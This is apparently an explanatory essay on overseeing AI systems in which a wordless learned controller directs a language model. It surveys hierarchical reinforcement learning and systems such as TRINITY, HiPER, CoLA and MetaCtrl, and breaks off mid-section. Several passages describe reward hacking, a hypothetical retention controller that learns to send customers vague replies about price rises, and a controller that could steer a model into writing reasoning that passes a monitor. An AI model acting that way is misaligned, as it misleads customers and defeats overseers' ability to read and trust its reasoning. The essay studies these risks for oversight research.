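# Overseeing AI systems in which a non-linguistic policy uses a language model as its tool

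## What it means for a learned controller to use a language model

An AI agent is a system that acts step by step to bring about some result, such as repairing software or keeping a warehouse stocked. In most agents in use in 2026, a language model works out what to do, writes a plan and calls other software to carry it out. Engineers can also reverse this arrangement, so that a separate learned component, which computes in numbers and writes no text, decides what should happen next, and a language model supplies the words or tool calls that make it happen. The reversal matters for oversight because people who supervise agents rely heavily on reading what the language model writes. If another component makes the decisions, that text may reveal little about why the system acted as it did.

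### Basic terms

A policy is a function that maps what a system observes to what it does next. Thermostats and chess programs both have one. In reinforcement learning, designers let a policy act, score the result with a number called the reward, and adjust the policy's parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Evolutionary training instead makes many slightly altered copies of the policy, scores each copy, and blends the better ones into the next version.

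The mathematics can be very short. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *TRINITY*, describe a small evolved policy that hands each step of a problem to one of several language models. They write it as

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(f_\theta(h(s))_a\big), \qquad J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$$

Here $s$ is the conversation so far and $h(s)$ is a vector of numbers that summarises it. The function $f_\theta$ gives every available action $a$ a score, and the exponential turns the scores into probabilities. A complete run $\tau$ earns a reward $R$ of 1 for success or 0 for failure, which is the only information the policy receives about what the designers want. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to maximise the expected reward $J$.

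A language model assigns probabilities to text. Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that the model predicts the next token (a chunk of a word) from the tokens before it, and produces a whole passage by repeating this. By the definition above, a language model is also a policy, with text as both its observation and its action. Unusually for a policy, it can write out much of its working, which is useful for oversight. The reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts is called chain of thought. A monitor is a person or model that reads a system's reasoning, messages or actions and flags problems.

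A network can contain information about a goal without producing any text about it. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, pass information through a stack of layers, and the residual stream is the vector of activations that each layer reads and adds to. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a specific fact from such activations. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-layer transformer trained to predict the next move of agents crossing a grid towards coloured squares. The training data held no labels for where each agent was heading, but a linear probe could still recover the agent's current destination from the residual stream, with more confidence as the agent made more moves. The researchers knew the right answers when they trained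 the probe because they had designed the tasks, an advantage that overseers often lack.

### Two ways to arrange the parts

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) describes language model agents as systems in which the language model forms the "executive centre". Herd (2023), in *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, also places it at the centre of the agent's thinking. Ordinary software around the model stores its notes, runs the tools it calls and feeds back the results. Herd notes that a developer can give human reviewers a transcript of the planning because it happens in language. The reviewers would need help from other AI systems, since he guesses that a capable agent might go through hundreds to millions of prompts and responses to produce one useful plan.

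In the reversed arrangement, the upper layer is a controller, a learned policy that decides what to do without reasoning in words. The lower layer is an executor, a language model that carries out the controller's choices by writing text or calling tools. The interface is whatever the controller passes to the executor. Developers can use the reward to train only the controller and leave the executor unchanged, but many methods in hierarchical reinforcement learning, the field that studies such layered policies, also train the lower layer.

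The language model may still write a full and sincere-looking chain of thought, but it will be about the task it was given, such as how to phrase a message. The reason for assigning that task lies in the controller, which produces no transcript.

### An example: keeping customers

Suppose a firm sells a subscription and contacts each customer 40 times. Before each contact a language model receives the customer's recent correspondence and writes eight drafts of a message. A small recurrent policy then picks one of the eight, and the firm sends it. "Recurrent" means that the policy carries a vector of numbers forward from one contact to the next, as a memory. With $x_t$ for the numerical data about the customer and the drafts at contact $t$, and $m_t$ for the memory, the controller is

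$$m_t = g_\theta(m_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid m_t), \qquad a_t \in \{1, \dots, 8\}.$$

After the fortieth contact, the reward is 1 if the customer still subscribes and 0 if not. The firm trains only the controller on this reward. The language model's weights stay fixed, and nothing about retention appears in its prompts.

Each time the controller chooses among eight drafts, the choice carries at most three bits of information, but over 40 contacts there are $8^{40}$, or roughly $10^{36}$, possible sequences of choices. The reward shapes which sequence the controller chooses, while a person who reviews messages one at a time sees only the individual steps.

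If customers who ask about a price rise tend to stay longer after a warm, vague reply than after a clear one, training could produce a controller that picks the vague draft when customers ask about a price rise and the clear draft at all other times. None of the messages would have to contain a false statement. A monitor who reads the language model's chain of thought would find a reasonable explanation of the tone and length of each of the eight drafts, but no explanation of why the controller chose draft five. That explanation is only in the controller's parameters and memory vector.

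The controller might equally have learned something harmless, such as that short messages work better on weekdays. The executor's reasoning could look the same in both cases, which makes it hard for the overseer to tell them apart.

### The argument that language agents are safer

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, make the best-developed case for keeping the language model as the top-level controller. A language agent, as they define it, is a language model together with files of ordinary sentences that serve as the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations. A surrounding program gives the sentences these roles by storing what the agent observes, then calling the language model to form a plan based on the stored beliefs and goals. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents run on a language model.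 One resident starts the day with the goal of standing in a local election and spends it canvassing the neighbours, and anyone can follow the project by reading the text.

They argue that this structure eases three familiar problems. One is reward misspecification, where the reward fails to capture what the designers wanted. In an experiment they cite, researchers wanted a system to stack a red brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, but the system learned to flip the red brick over instead. A language agent can take the instruction in English, and its language model has enough common sense to distinguish stacking the brick from flipping it.

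In goal misgeneralization, the reward is right, but the system learns a goal that only correlated with success in training. One system learned to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce, and when keys became plentiful it kept collecting them for their own sake. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect a language agent to treat keys as a means, because its stated goal mentions chests. The remaining problem is that neural networks are hard to interpret. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that the language model inside a language agent is as opaque as any other network, but argue that people can inspect the agent's plans because they are sentences in a file.

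They attach numbers to the argument, which they offer as an illustration. They start from four probabilities by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, all conditional on the arrival of artificial general intelligence:

- 0.4 that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones of similar ability
- 0.65 that some systems will then meet inputs that lead them to seek power
- 0.4 that this power-seeking will grow until humanity permanently loses control
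- 0.95 that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe

The product is about 10 percent. They suggest that language agents could cut the first and third figures by a factor of ten and halve the second, which would reduce the product to 0.05 percent. More modest cuts would reduce it to 1.9 percent.

All of this assumes an architecture in which whatever selects the agent's actions does so by processing the written goals and plans. That assumption is false in the customer example, where the goal enters as a 0 or a 1 after the fortieth contact, and the plan, if there is one, is a pattern in a vector. The three problems therefore return. First, "still subscribes" is a poor stand-in for "is well served", because a customer who could not find the cancellation page counts as a success. Second, the controller may have learned a habit that merely correlated with retention among last year's customers.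 Third, there is no file of written goals and plans to read.

The estimate depends heavily on the premise. The third figure fell because overseers could detect and disable agents whose written plans involved seeking power. Restoring that figure alone would raise the estimate from 0.05 percent to about 0.5 percent, and restoring all three would return it to 10 percent.

Other parts of the argument also hold in the customer example but don't protect anyone. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that the language model inside an agent has no incentive to mislead, because it is not told that its outputs drive the agent's actions and its weights do not change during use. This is true of the firm's language model, but the pressure to find whatever keeps customers paying acts on the controller instead.

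None of this refutes their paper, whose claim covers only one architecture. They warn against a future in which large learned policies act on the world without stating plans in natural language. They also suggest that if language agents lack practical skill, developers could add modules trained by reinforcement learning for narrow tasks while keeping the natural-language reasoning in control. The controller design reverses this arrangement by putting the learned policy in control and making the language model its tool.

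### The temptation to train the outer loop

Commenters in early forum discussions of these proposals doubted that developers would leave the language model in command. One commenter on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's post observed that people plan with everything their brains have absorbed, including what they could never write down, whereas a language agent can plan only with what has been written down. If that makes it a worse planner, competition will favour other designs.

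The same worry came up in the discussion of Herd's proposal, in which fresh copies of a language model review an agent's plans before it acts. Herd argued that an agent without further reinforcement learning is under no direct pressure to become deceptive. He hoped that developers would not train a "control network" to run the agent's outer loop, which decides what to ask the language model and how to use the answer, because that would bring back the problem of optimizing a goal nobody has carefully defined. A reader replied that using reinforcement learning on the outer loop looked like a "no-brainer from a capabilities standpoint". The one alternative the reader saw was to train the loop in advance, freeze it at deployment and add the reviewer only afterwards, so that the reviewer's verdicts never shape the loop. Freezing would keep the controller from learning to satisfy the reviewer,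 but it would not correct a bad goal the controller had already acquired, and a reviewer of text would have trouble finding one.

A short story in the same literature, *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, separates the optimizing from the language model in another way. A model with no goals responds to a request for paperclips by writing a script. The script runs a loop that prompts the model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. The relentless search that follows happens in this loop around the model. The story is a thought experiment, not evidence of what real systems do. Its loop is also easier to oversee than a trained controller, because it consists of code and prompts that a person can read.

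The forum sceptics were right that developers would be tempted by reinforcement learning, and developers have since taken it up on a large scale. So far, though, they have mostly applied it to the language model itself, and less to a separate controller as the sceptics expected. At AI Engineer, a developers' conference, one speaker defined an agent as a model plus its surrounding software, which trainers place in an environment with a scoring rule. Calvin University's *Training Pipeline*, a set of course slides, lists tool use among the skills that trainers can score automatically, by checking that the model called the right tool with the right arguments. Such training raises problems of its own, but the network that receives the reward is also the one that writes the reasoning.

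Firms could still have a commercial reason to use separate controllers. A company that rents a language model from a supplier usually cannot retrain it freely, but it can train a selector outside it. Xu and colleagues cite closed models as a motive for their design, and their coordinator has fewer than 20,000 trainable parameters. The firm in the customer example would be in a similar position.

### Four interfaces, and systems that only partly fit

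The interface determines how much of the controller's decision an outsider can see. Four kinds recur:

- With a choice of model, the controller decides which language model handles the next step and, in some systems, in what role.
- With a choice of draft, the executor writes several candidate texts and the controller picks the one that goes out.
- With a structured intent, the controller hands over a plan in a fixed format, such as a set of game moves, and the executor puts it into words.
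- With a change to activations, the controller alters the numbers inside the executor while it runs, so that no readable instruction passes between them.

Real systems are seldom as clean as the customer example. In TRINITY, the component that picks the model is a tiny network, but its input is the internal state of a small language model whose text the system discards. The controller is therefore part language model, although it explains nothing in words. The same is true of any product that builds on it, such as Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*. Cicero, the Diplomacy-playing system introduced in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Meta Fundamental AI Research Diplomacy Team, 2022), plans its moves with a separate strategic component, but it also uses conversations with other players to infer their intentions, so language informs its plans as well as conveying them. The system built by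 Kobayashi and colleagues comes closest to a controller that steers by activations alone, but its executor predicts moves on a grid or the joint movements of a simulated four-legged robot, and it has no chain of thought to read.

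## How hierarchical reinforcement learning puts the goal in the upper layer

In the customer example, the controller makes 40 choices while the language model beneath it writes tens of thousands of tokens. Hierarchical reinforcement learning has a standard way to describe this arrangement, in which each choice in the upper layer sets off many small steps in the lower one. Its mathematics also shows which layer the reward changes during training, and therefore which layer comes to pursue the goal.

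### Options and their value

The basic unit is the option, a course of action that runs for several steps and then ends, and that the upper layer chooses as a whole. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiPER*, trace the idea to a 1999 paper by Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an option $o$ by three parts:

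- The start condition $I_o(s)$ determines whether the option can begin in state $s$.
- The inner policy $\pi_o(s)$ picks the low-level actions while the option runs.
- The stopping rule $\beta_o(s)$ determines whether the option ends in state $s$.

A warehouse robot might have an option for driving to the loading bay. The option can start whenever the robot is free and charged, its inner policy controls the wheels, and it stops when the robot arrives or finds the way blocked. The upper layer decides only that the robot should go to the loading bay.

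To choose well, the upper layer needs an estimate of the reward that each option leads to. Write $Q(s,o)$ for the expected total reward if it starts option $o$ in state $s$ and picks the best available option every time after that. If the option runs for $k$ steps and stops in state $s'$, then

$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^{i}\, r_{i+1} \;+\; \gamma^{k}\max_{o'} Q(s',o')\Big].$$

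The sum is the reward that arrives while the option runs, and the last term is the value of the best option available once it has stopped. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. Because of the exponent $k$, everything after a ten-step option is discounted by ten steps, so bundling steps into one option does not increase the computed value. If every option lasts one step, the formula becomes the ordinary equation for single actions. The general version is called semi-Markov because the next state depends only on the present state and the option, as in a Markov process, but the time until the next decision varies.

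To learn $Q$ from experience, a controller needs to know where the option started, which option it was, how much reward it earned, how long it took and where it stopped, but not what happened in between. Learning therefore takes fewer resources, and a controller can become very good at choosing options without representing how the lower layer carries them out.

### Forty choices to credit

The retention controller fits this scheme, although its options are very simple. An option can start when a contact with the customer is due. Its inner policy sends the chosen draft and records any reply, and the option ends when the next contact is due. All rewards are zero until the firm checks, after the fortieth contact, whether the customer still subscribes. Because the number of contacts is fixed, there is little reason to discount rewards, so $\gamma$ can be 1.

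At the fortieth contact, $Q(s_{40},o)$ is simply the probability that the customer stays after receiving draft $o$. Suppose that the customer has asked about a price rise, and that this probability is 0.70 with the clear draft and 0.74 with the vague one. To a controller that picks the better draft, the state is worth 0.74. Now go back one contact. Suppose that a clear draft at contact 39 leads to a price question at contact 40 half the time, and otherwise to a routine exchange worth 0.82. A vague draft leads to the price question only a quarter of the time. Then

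$$Q(s_{39},\text{clear}) = 0.5 \times 0.74 + 0.5 \times 0.82 = 0.78,$$
$$Q(s_{39},\text{vague}) = 0.25 \times 0.74 + 0.75 \times 0.82 = 0.80.$$

The vague draft scores higher at contact 39, although no reward arrives there. Repeating the calculation carries the final reward of 0 or 1 back to the first contact.

The firm's controller stores a probability for each draft, not a table of values, so the firm would more likely train it with a policy gradient. This method raises the probability of choices that preceded good outcomes:

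$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_{t=1}^{40} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid m_t)\Big].$$

The result $R$ is the same in all 40 terms, so when a single customer renews, every choice gets equal credit, including the bad ones. The useful choices stand out only when the firm averages over many customers, and the more choices share one result, the more customers it needs. If a draft runs to 100 tokens, eight drafts for each of 40 contacts come to 32,000 tokens. Training the language model directly on retention would spread the same 0 or 1 over all of them. Peng and colleagues describe this as a general problem for language model agents, which may produce tens of thousands of tokens before they receive any meaningful feedback. Even a firm with full access to the language model's weights might therefore prefer to attach the reward to a controller, because that makes it easier to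 learn from so little feedback.

### A frozen language model becomes part of the environment

Suppose the controller picks an option $o_t$, a language model with fixed weights $\phi$ writes some text $x_t$, and the world responds. Leaving aside the starting state, the probability of a complete run is

$$P(\tau)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(o_t\mid s_t)\; p_\phi(x_t\mid s_t,o_t)\; P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,x_t).$$

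Training adjusts only $\theta$, the controller's parameters. In the gradient of $\log P(\tau)$ with respect to $\theta$, the language model's factor drops out along with the world's, because neither contains $\theta$. What remains is the sum of controller terms in the policy gradient above. The other two factors combine into a single rule for how the state changes after each choice:

$$\tilde P(s'\mid s,o)=\sum_x p_\phi(x\mid s,o)\,P(s'\mid s,x).$$

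For the controller, then, the language model has the same standing as the email system and the customers, as one of the things that determine what happens after a choice. It has the same standing in the customer example, although there the model writes its drafts before the controller chooses, so they reach the controller as part of the state.

Because the reward does not change the language model's weights, what the supplier's tests established about its behaviour on given inputs still holds. However, a controller can learn patterns in the model's writing just as it learns patterns in customers' behaviour. For instance, if drafts about refunds tend to be ambiguous, and ambiguity keeps people subscribed, the controller could exploit this even though nobody trained the language model to be ambiguous.

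### Training the lower layer too

If the firm trains both layers on retention, the language model's weights receive a gradient of their own:

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_t \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(x_t\mid s_t,o_t)\Big].$$

Training makes wording that preceded a renewal more likely, whatever the controller asked for. The language model can then acquire habits that serve retention, and removing the controller would no longer remove the goal. This may help overseers in one respect, because the reward has now changed the network that writes the reasoning, and traces of the goal may appear there. But if training also covers the reasoning tokens, the same pressure acts on them and could make the reasoning less informative.

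Joint training can also change what the instructions mean. With a frozen language model, an instruction to be warm keeps its ordinary English meaning. After the two layers have adapted to each other, the same instruction may produce whatever kind of message kept customers paying, which would make a log of instructions harder to interpret.

Another option is to train the lower layer on its own reward. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Divide and Conquer* for agents that carry out household tasks and science experiments in text-based simulations. A planner writes a sub-task, and a lower-level policy then acts for $c$ steps. The planner receives the sum of the environment's rewards over those steps, as in the semi-Markov equation but without discounting. The lower level receives 1 if it completed the sub-task and 0 if not. For example, if the task is to boil water and the sub-task is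 to reach the kitchen, the lower level receives 1 for reaching the kitchen, even if the water never boils.

In the customer example, the firm might reward the language model for matching a tone that the controller requested. The model would get better at being vague on request, without any training signal about retention. The goal of retaining customers would stay in the controller, though the model would become more useful for achieving it. How well this separation holds depends on the test of completion, because a test that happened to favour messages that retain customers would also train the model to retain them.

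The two levels are less separate in Hu and colleagues' system than their two rewards suggest. Both use the same language model with the same trained additions, and only a short prompt determines which role the network performs. An update that improves the planner therefore also changes the weights used to carry out its plans.

### One language model in both roles

HiPER does away with the separate layers altogether. At every turn a single language model writes a decision to keep or switch its current subgoal, then the subgoal in words, then an action such as opening a cupboard. If it keeps the subgoal, it copies the old text. Write $d=1$ for a switch and $d=0$ for keeping, $g$ for the current subgoal and $a$ for the action. In state $s$, the probability of one turn's output is then

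$$P(\text{turn}) = P(d\mid s,g_{\text{old}})\times P(g\mid s)^{d}\times P(a\mid s,g).$$

This is an option in written form. The subgoal $g$ is its name, the last factor is its inner policy, and $d$ serves as its stopping rule.

Peng and colleagues train all three outputs on the task reward but calculate credit separately for each. An action gets credit if it did better than the model's estimate of what the current subgoal would yield. A new subgoal gets credit for all the turns until the next switch. The decision to switch gets credit when replanning looked more valuable than carrying on. They prove that this way of dividing credit leaves the gradient correct on average, apart from the usual approximation errors, and makes it less noisy than treating every turn alike.

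HiPER, using a 7-billion-parameter model, completed 97.4 percent of tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and 83.3 percent in WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The best earlier method scored 6.6 and 8.3 points lower. Agents trained without the hierarchy often lost track of multi-stage tasks. One that was asked to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet headed for the cabinet before it had picked up the cup.

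This design appeals to overseers because a line such as "find a cup" appears in the log before the agent opens the first cupboard. It is close to the arrangement Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had in mind, where the agent acts on plans that people can read. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the subgoal accurately describes what the agent is doing. It reinforces whatever subgoal text came before success, so a phrase could be a useful cue for the network and still mislead a human reader.

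The written subgoals are also less stable than the format implies. Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, trained smaller models with the published HiPER code. By the end of training, the agent was discarding a subgoal only one turn old on 55 percent of turns in the household tasks and 60 percent in the shopping tasks. In one training run, only 1.6 percent of outputs still followed the required format. Someone reading a log of one-turn subgoals would learn what the agent was about to do, but not what the next ten turns were for.

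The remedy is to add a small penalty to the keep-or-switch decision for dropping a subgoal after one turn or holding on to one for too long, with eight turns as the threshold. The task reward is unchanged. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, hasty replacements fell to 7 and 15 percent of turns, and subgoals lasted 4.0 and 2.9 turns on average. Success rose from 83.3 to 91.4 percent on the household tasks and from 61.4 to 69.3 percent on the shopping tasks. These averages come from three training runs each, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the household gain is 0.2 to 16 points. Still, the result is encouraging for oversight, since longer-lasting subgoals are easier to follow and here they came with better performance. The penalty acts only on how long a subgoal lasts, so it does not ensure that the text is accurate.

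### Internal reinforcement learning, step by step

Kobayashi and colleagues built a system at the opposite extreme, where the upper layer chooses vectors of numbers and neither layer uses words. They call the method internal reinforcement learning because the controller acts on the inside of another network.

The lower layer is a pretrained sequence model. It learns to predict the next action and the next observation from recordings of expert agents, without rewards or goal labels.

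The recordings come from two environments. The first is a seven-by-seven grid with four walls and eight coloured squares, where the agent must step on colours in a set order within 100 moves. Stepping on a wrong colour ends the attempt. Each subgoal is a fixed pair of colours. The recordings show tasks with three subgoals, and the test task has six, or twelve colours in a row. In the second environment, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant must visit coloured areas on a smaller grid, and the model sets the torque on each of its eight joints. The recordings for the ant cover sequences of three colours, and the test requires four, in a combination the recordings never show.

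In the grid world, a linear probe's accuracy at identifying the current subgoal rises from about 30 percent to about 50 percent roughly halfway through the network. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time, since there are four possible subgoals. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because an agent's first few moves often fit several destinations.

**Steering at mid-depth.** The researchers then tested whether they could set the subgoal as well as read it. Halfway through the network, they changed the residual stream activations $e$ by

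$$e \leftarrow e + Ue,$$

where $U$ is a matrix of learned numbers. They first trained one matrix per subgoal, using the true labels. Switching these matrices on in the right order solved the longer test tasks at a high rate, with no change to the model's own weights. Steering worked best near the middle of the network, whereas the probe kept working well into the later layers, so the best place to read a subgoal is not necessarily the best place to set one.

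**The metacontroller.** The next step was to do without labels. Kobayashi and colleagues froze the sequence model and attached a second network, the metacontroller, which produces a short code $z$ of eight numbers and expands it into a matrix $U$. At each step it also produces a proposal $\tilde z_t$ for a new code and a switching value $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, and combines them as

$$z_t = \beta_t\,\tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)\,z_{t-1}.$$

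When $\beta_t$ is near 0, the old code stays in use, and when it is near 1, the new code replaces it. The metacontroller trains on recordings of experts, solely to help the frozen model predict the experts' actions. During training, its input is the whole recording, including future steps, because an agent's destination is often clear only on arrival. A penalty limits how much information the codes can carry, which makes the metacontroller less likely to encode every move in advance.

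This training includes no information about subgoals and no reward for switching rarely. Even so, the switching value settled close to 0 or 1 and jumped at almost exactly the moments when the expert moved on to a new subgoal. The method had found both the options and their stopping rule. It needed clean data, though, as the metacontroller compressed the recordings into codes better the closer they came to optimal behaviour.

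**Reinforcement learning over codes.** Only now does a reward appear. The researchers replace the part of the metacontroller that looks into the future with a small recurrent policy that sees only the past. This policy is the controller. It learns by repeating a loop:

1. The controller reads the residual stream and outputs a code $z$.
2. The frozen metacontroller turns the code into a matrix $U$.
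3. The frozen sequence model runs with $e + Ue$ in place of $e$ and produces an action, and the environment moves on one step.
4. If the switching value is below a threshold, step 3 repeats with the same code. Otherwise the controller receives the reward accumulated so far and chooses again.

The reward is 1 for completing the whole sequence and 0 for anything else. If the switches line up with the subgoals, the controller in the grid world has about six choices to credit instead of as many as 100 moves. An appendix works out the effect on learning for the simple case of a single code per run. The noise in the gradient grows with the number of steps when training goes through the individual actions, but not when it goes through the codes. This advantage depends on having found compact codes that last, since the noise when training through codes grows with the length of the code.

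### What worked, and why freezing mattered

A pretrained model that picks its actions one at a time completes the full sequence in a test task about once in a million attempts, so standard reinforcement learning almost never gets a reward to learn from. It failed in both environments, as did CompILE, an earlier method for finding options in recordings, and a version of the metacontroller that had to pick a new code at every step. That version began with a fairly high success rate but could not improve on it, which suggests that long-lasting codes help with assigning credit as well as with exploring. Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate within a million episodes in both environments. For the ant, success is measured relative to the expert, which completes about 70 percent of the test tasks.

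In another failed variant, the most relevant one for choosing between frozen and joint training, the researchers trained the metacontroller and the sequence model together. For most settings, this system switched once at the start of each run and never again. Its codes no longer corresponded to subgoals, and the success rate of reinforcement learning with those codes stayed near zero. For the ant, this happened even though the sequence model started from its pretrained weights. So in these environments, freezing the lower layer improved performance and kept the interface meaningful. If the same held for language models, developers would have their own reasons to keep the executor frozen.

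The codes are only moderately reliable guides to where the ant will go. Kobayashi and colleagues collected codes that were active when the ant reached the blue area, then imposed them partway through other runs. The ant reached blue 36 percent of the time, up from 23 percent without the intervention. For a pair of colours that never occurred in that order in the recordings, success rose from 10 to 24 percent. An overseer who labelled such a code "go to blue" would be right that it makes the ant more likely to reach blue, but the ant would often fail to get there.

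None of these were language tasks, and the researchers built a tidy structure of subgoals into the environments. They therefore warn against reading too much into how much the method outperformed others. They name reasoning in language models as a promising place to try the approach next. Ordinary text may be harder, since few documents show somebody pursuing a sequence of goals near-optimally.

### Latent actions in language models

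Researchers have already applied parts of this design to models that write text, and they call the numerical codes latent actions. Adding a vector to a language model's residual stream is a common technique, but the standard version adds the same vector at every token. *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions* (2026) argues that this suits multi-step reasoning badly, because the most useful direction for the vector changes from one phase of the reasoning to the next. The system therefore needs a way to decide when to change the direction, and a trained controller is one option.

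The most developed example is CoLA, which Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Controlling Large Language Model with Latent Actions*. They started from Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, and added two networks. During pretraining, one network assigns each token a code from a fixed list, based on the token and the text before it. The language model learns to predict the token from the earlier text and this code. The other network, a policy with 2 billion parameters, learns to predict the code from the earlier text alone. When the system generates text, the policy picks a code for each token and the language model writes the most likely token given that code, so all the randomness in the text comes from the policy.

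During reinforcement learning, Jia and colleagues kept the language model fixed and used the reward to train only the policy. For harder problems, they first fine-tuned the language model on worked examples. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, CoLA scored 42.4 percent, compared with 38.2 for the same base model trained in the ordinary way. In ALFWorld, it completed 74.6 percent of unfamiliar tasks, compared with 71.6.

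One experiment by Jia and colleagues helps show what freezing protects. When developers train a language model against an imperfect reward model, they usually add a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. Jia and colleagues removed the penalty and had GPT-4 compare the results with those of the penalised version. The ordinary model won under 4 percent of comparisons, while CoLA won about 53 percent. When asked for the longest river in Africa, CoLA named the Nile, but the ordinary model asked for clarification, a habit that the reward model evidently scored highly.

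This is a benefit, but it could make some problems harder to notice. Anyone who read the ordinary model's answers could see that it was exploiting the reward. A frozen language model keeps writing fluent text, so a controller that has found a flaw in the reward would have to exploit it by choosing among sensible-looking sentences. The retention controller's preference for vague drafts is a problem of this kind.

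In *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions*, Li, Lang and colleagues (2026) extend the method to models that converse about images, which brings it closer to the customer example. They freeze the text-writing model and train a policy that picks one of 128 codes for each token. Another model judged the replies in role-playing and personalised conversation, and this approach did about 4 percent better than ordinary token-by-token reinforcement learning.

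In both systems each code lasts for one token, so the controller makes as many decisions as it would if it chose the tokens directly. The gain comes from choosing among 128 codes instead of a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. A reply in these tests averages around 200 tokens, which allows about $10^{421}$ possible sequences of codes. That is up to 1,400 bits per reply, compared with three bits for each of the retention controller's choices. With that much capacity, a controller is doing a good part of the writing itself.

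Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri (2026), in *OLLM*, attach a small module to a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model and give it ten choices per token. They call these choices options, although each lasts only one token and has no stopping rule. On competition mathematics, the model could answer about 70 percent of problems correctly if a selector always picked the best option, compared with 51 percent for conventional fine-tuning. This ceiling shows how much a good controller might gain. Sharma and colleagues trained their selector by imitation and leave reinforcement learning for later work.

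For choices that last longer than a token, the nearest example is *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a system that manages how long another model reasons. A frozen reasoning model writes to the end of a paragraph, and a controller then tells it to continue as before, be more concise, skip ahead or finish. Every instruction except the first is a short piece of text added to the reasoning so far. The controller earns reward for a correct final answer, with a bonus if the reasoning was shorter than in other correct attempts at the same problem. This is a proper hierarchy, with one decision per paragraph and one reward at the end. However, the controller is itself a language model, with 4 billion parameters, and reads the reasoning before it chooses, so this is not a pure case of a non-linguistic policy using a language model.

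The systems differ on the features that matter most for oversight:

| System | What the upper layer chooses | How long a choice lasts | Does the reward change the lower layer's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | A subgoal in words | Until the model decides to switch | Yes, one model does both jobs |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | A code of eight numbers | Until a learned switch | No, but the lower layer writes no text |
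| Jia and colleagues | A code from a learned list | One token | No |
| Li and colleagues | One of 128 codes | One token | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | One of ten codes | One token | No reward training so far |
| Wen and colleagues | One of four readable instructions | About a paragraph | No |

None of them combines wordless codes that last for many steps with a language model that writes text. Internal reinforcement learning on a language model would produce that combination, which would be the hardest to oversee.

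MetaCtrl also shows how far a controller can change a frozen model's reasoning. On the 7-billion-parameter model that Wen and colleagues used in training, the controller raised average accuracy by 4.7 points and cut the amount of text by 53 percent. With no further training, the same controller halved the output of a different model with 14 billion parameters and raised its accuracy by 2.9 points. On a 32-billion-parameter model, it cut the text by 46 percent and barely changed accuracy. When a far larger language model with no training as a controller took the same role, accuracy was 7.6 points lower on average, so the skill came from the reward rather than general ability.

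In each case about half of the written reasoning disappeared, although none of the reasoning model's weights had changed. CoLA showed a similar effect in a number puzzle. When the system was rewarded for setting out its reasoning in a given format, it adopted that format after about ten training steps, again with only the policy learning. Freezing an executor prevents the reward from changing its weights, but its chain of thought also depends on its inputs and activations, and the controller influences both. If the controller's reward included a monitor's verdict on the reasoning, the controller could learn to get the executor to write reasoning that passes, without any change to the executor's weights.

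## Controllers that choose which model works or which draft is used

The controllers in CoLA and MetaCtrl change a language model's activations or add to its reasoning text. A controller can instead just choose which of several language models handles the next step or which of several drafts is used. Selection also works with rented models, and at least one company now sells a product built on it.

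### How TRINITY picks a model and a role

The coordinator in TRINITY is built on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model. It directs a pool of seven larger ones: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and four open-weight entries, two of which are the same model with reasoning switched on and off. Each turn has four steps:

1. The small model processes the question and every message so far.
2. The system takes the hidden state, a vector of 1,024 activations, at the second-to-last token.
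3. A single matrix turns this vector into ten scores, seven for the models and three for the roles.
4. The system picks a model and a role from these scores, adds a short prompt for the role, and sends the transcript to the chosen model. The reply joins the transcript.

A thinker plans or criticises, a worker produces part of the solution, and a verifier accepts the current answer or asks for a revision. The run ends when a verifier accepts or after five turns.

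The matrix has 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 weights. Xu and colleagues also train 9,216 numbers that strengthen or weaken directions the small model's weight matrices already use. The total is 19,456 trained parameters.

Keeping the text the small model writes would not help an overseer much, because the matrix takes the hidden state directly as input and training does not link the text to the choice.

The controller decides when to ask for a verdict and which model gives it, so the verifier may provide less assurance than its plain-English verdicts suggest. TRINITY's reward depended on whether the final answer was correct, which favours accurate verifiers. If wrong answers could sometimes earn the reward, the same training could favour lenient verifiers.

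### Evolution against reinforcement learning

Xu and colleagues trained the coordinator with an evolutionary algorithm called sep-CMA-ES. Each generation starts from the current parameters $\theta$ and creates about 32 altered copies:

$$\theta_i^{(k)} = \theta_i + \sigma\, d_i\, \varepsilon_i^{(k)}.$$

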